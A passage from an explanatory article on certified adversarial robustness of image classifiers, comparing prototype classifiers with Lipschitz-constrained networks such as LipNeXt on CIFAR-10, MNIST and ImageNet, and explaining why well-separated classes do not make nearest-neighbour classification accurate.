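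| LOT-20 | 18 million | 77.1% | 64.3% | 48.8% | 35.2% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 54.3% | 40.2% |
| LipNeXt, smaller | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 53.3% | 41.3% |
| LipNeXt, larger | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 57.4% | 44.1% |
| LipNeXt, artificial images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 63.6% | 55.2% |

The best deterministic network in Voráček and Hein's comparison led PNPC by 19 points. The larger LipNeXt model leads PNPC by 31 points, and the one trained on artificial images leads by 40. Size alone doesn't explain the gap, since LOT-20 has fewer parameters than PNPC and certifies 22 points more. AOL, another network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1, certifies 49.0% of the images at three times the radius, which is about as many as PNPC classifies correctly without an attack.

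On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a LipNeXt model with two billion parameters has an accuracy of 57.0% and a CRA of 41.2% at radius 36/255. A separately trained model has an accuracy of 41.0% and a CRA of 22.4% at radius 1. Limiting the Lipschitz constant reduces accuracy. *LiST* (2026), which proposes a training method for networks with such a limit, notes that a rigid limit can also prevent the large margins that certificates need.

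The main papers on certified prototypes, by Saralajew and colleagues and by Voráček and Hein, stop at CIFAR-10. Khan and colleagues used ten ImageNet classes, but their robustness figures come from attacks, not proofs. There is no obvious mathematical obstacle to certifying prototype classifiers on larger datasets. The last layer of a network typically scores class $c$ by $\langle u_c, \varphi(x)\rangle$, where $u_c$ is a learned vector and $\varphi(x)$ is the embedding. If all the $u_c$ have the same length, the class with the highest score is the one whose $u_c$ is closest to the embedding, so the network is already a nearest-prototype classifier with one prototype per class. A prototype classifier on top of LipNeXt's layers might therefore do about as well as LipNeXt itself.

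### Does the MNIST lead still hold?

It is uncertain whether PNPC still has the highest deterministic CRA on MNIST at ℓ2 radius 1.58. Khan and colleagues repeated the claim in 2026, but cited the 2022 result and did not test it against newer networks. Hu and colleagues report no MNIST results.

Fazlyab and colleagues report an improvement over earlier certified networks. Their training resembles PNPC's in that it rewards a larger lower bound on the distance from each training example to the decision boundary. This bound is the usual certificate for Lipschitz networks, except that it uses a separate Lipschitz constant for the score lead over each rival class.

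They also found a better bound on the Lipschitz constant. Consider a layer that computes $Hx + G\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$, where $H$, $G$ and $W$ are matrices. The usual bound is $\|H\| + \|G\|\,\|W\|$. But ReLU equals half its input plus half the input's absolute value, and the second part changes at most half as fast as the input. Moving the first part into the linear term gives

$$\left\|H + \tfrac12 GW\right\| + \tfrac12\,\|G\|\,\|W\| .$$

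For example, if $H = W = 1$ and $G = -1$, the layer returns negative inputs unchanged and replaces positive ones with zero. It never increases the distance between two inputs, yet the usual Lipschitz bound is 2. The new bound is ½ + ½ = 1, which is exact. If loose Lipschitz bounds weaken a network's certificates, a tighter bound like this can raise CRA without changing the classifier's decisions.

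A network would have to certify more than 73.0% of the test images at radius 1.58 to overtake PNPC. GloRob fell over ten percentage points short of that. It seems achievable given how far networks have advanced on CIFAR-10, so PNPC's lead is best treated as a result from 2022.

### Why well-separated classes don't help nearest neighbours

1-NN correctly classifies 96.9% of the test images on MNIST but only 35.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%. Digits have a plain background and a fairly fixed position, so two images of a 7 tend to share many bright pixels. Two photographs of dogs may have nothing in common pixel by pixel, while photographs of a dog and a horse on similar grass can have similar pixel values.

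This may seem to conflict with *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), which found that in four image datasets, including CIFAR-10, any two images with different labels are at least $2r$ apart in ℓ∞. Here $r$ is far larger than the changes in typical attacks. The paper also proved that when classes are separated this way, a classifier exists that is both perfectly accurate and robust up to radius $r$.

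One such classifier is 1-NN with every possible image of each class as a prototype. Every unmodified image is then a prototype, so the guarantee Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved for 1-NN covers every change smaller than $r$.

In practice, 1-NN stores only the training images. Separation guarantees that a new image is at least $2r$ from any image of another class, but it may be much farther than that from every stored image of its own class. Its closest training image can then easily have the wrong label.

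The problem is clearer in an invented dataset where each image has 3,072 values, as in CIFAR-10. The first value is 0.2 for one class and 0.8 for the other, and the rest are random numbers between 0 and 1. Images from different classes are always at least 0.6 apart in ℓ∞. A classifier that uses only the first value makes no mistakes and tolerates any ℓ∞ change below 0.3.

1-NN has to use all the values. Under ℓ2, a difference in class adds 0.36 to the squared distance, while the random values add about 512, with a standard deviation of about 10 across stored images. With 50,000 training images, 1-NN would be only about 54% accurate. Under ℓ∞, its accuracy would be about 50%, because some random value almost always differs by more than 0.6.

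Images with thousands of pixels are also easy to separate in ℓ∞, since a single large difference is enough. If the labels of CIFAR-10 were shuffled at random, most pairs of images with different labels would still be far apart, with near-duplicates as the main exception. Separation is therefore weak evidence that an image's closest neighbours share its label, which 1-NN relies on to classify accurately.

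A trained network can learn which features to ignore, as the classifier that looks at one value does. But the separation result only proves that a suitable classifier exists, and doesn't show how to find one from a limited number of examples. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that the main difficulty is learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data. LipNeXt's results fit this view, since adding artificial images raised the 256-million-parameter model's CRA on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 79.2%.
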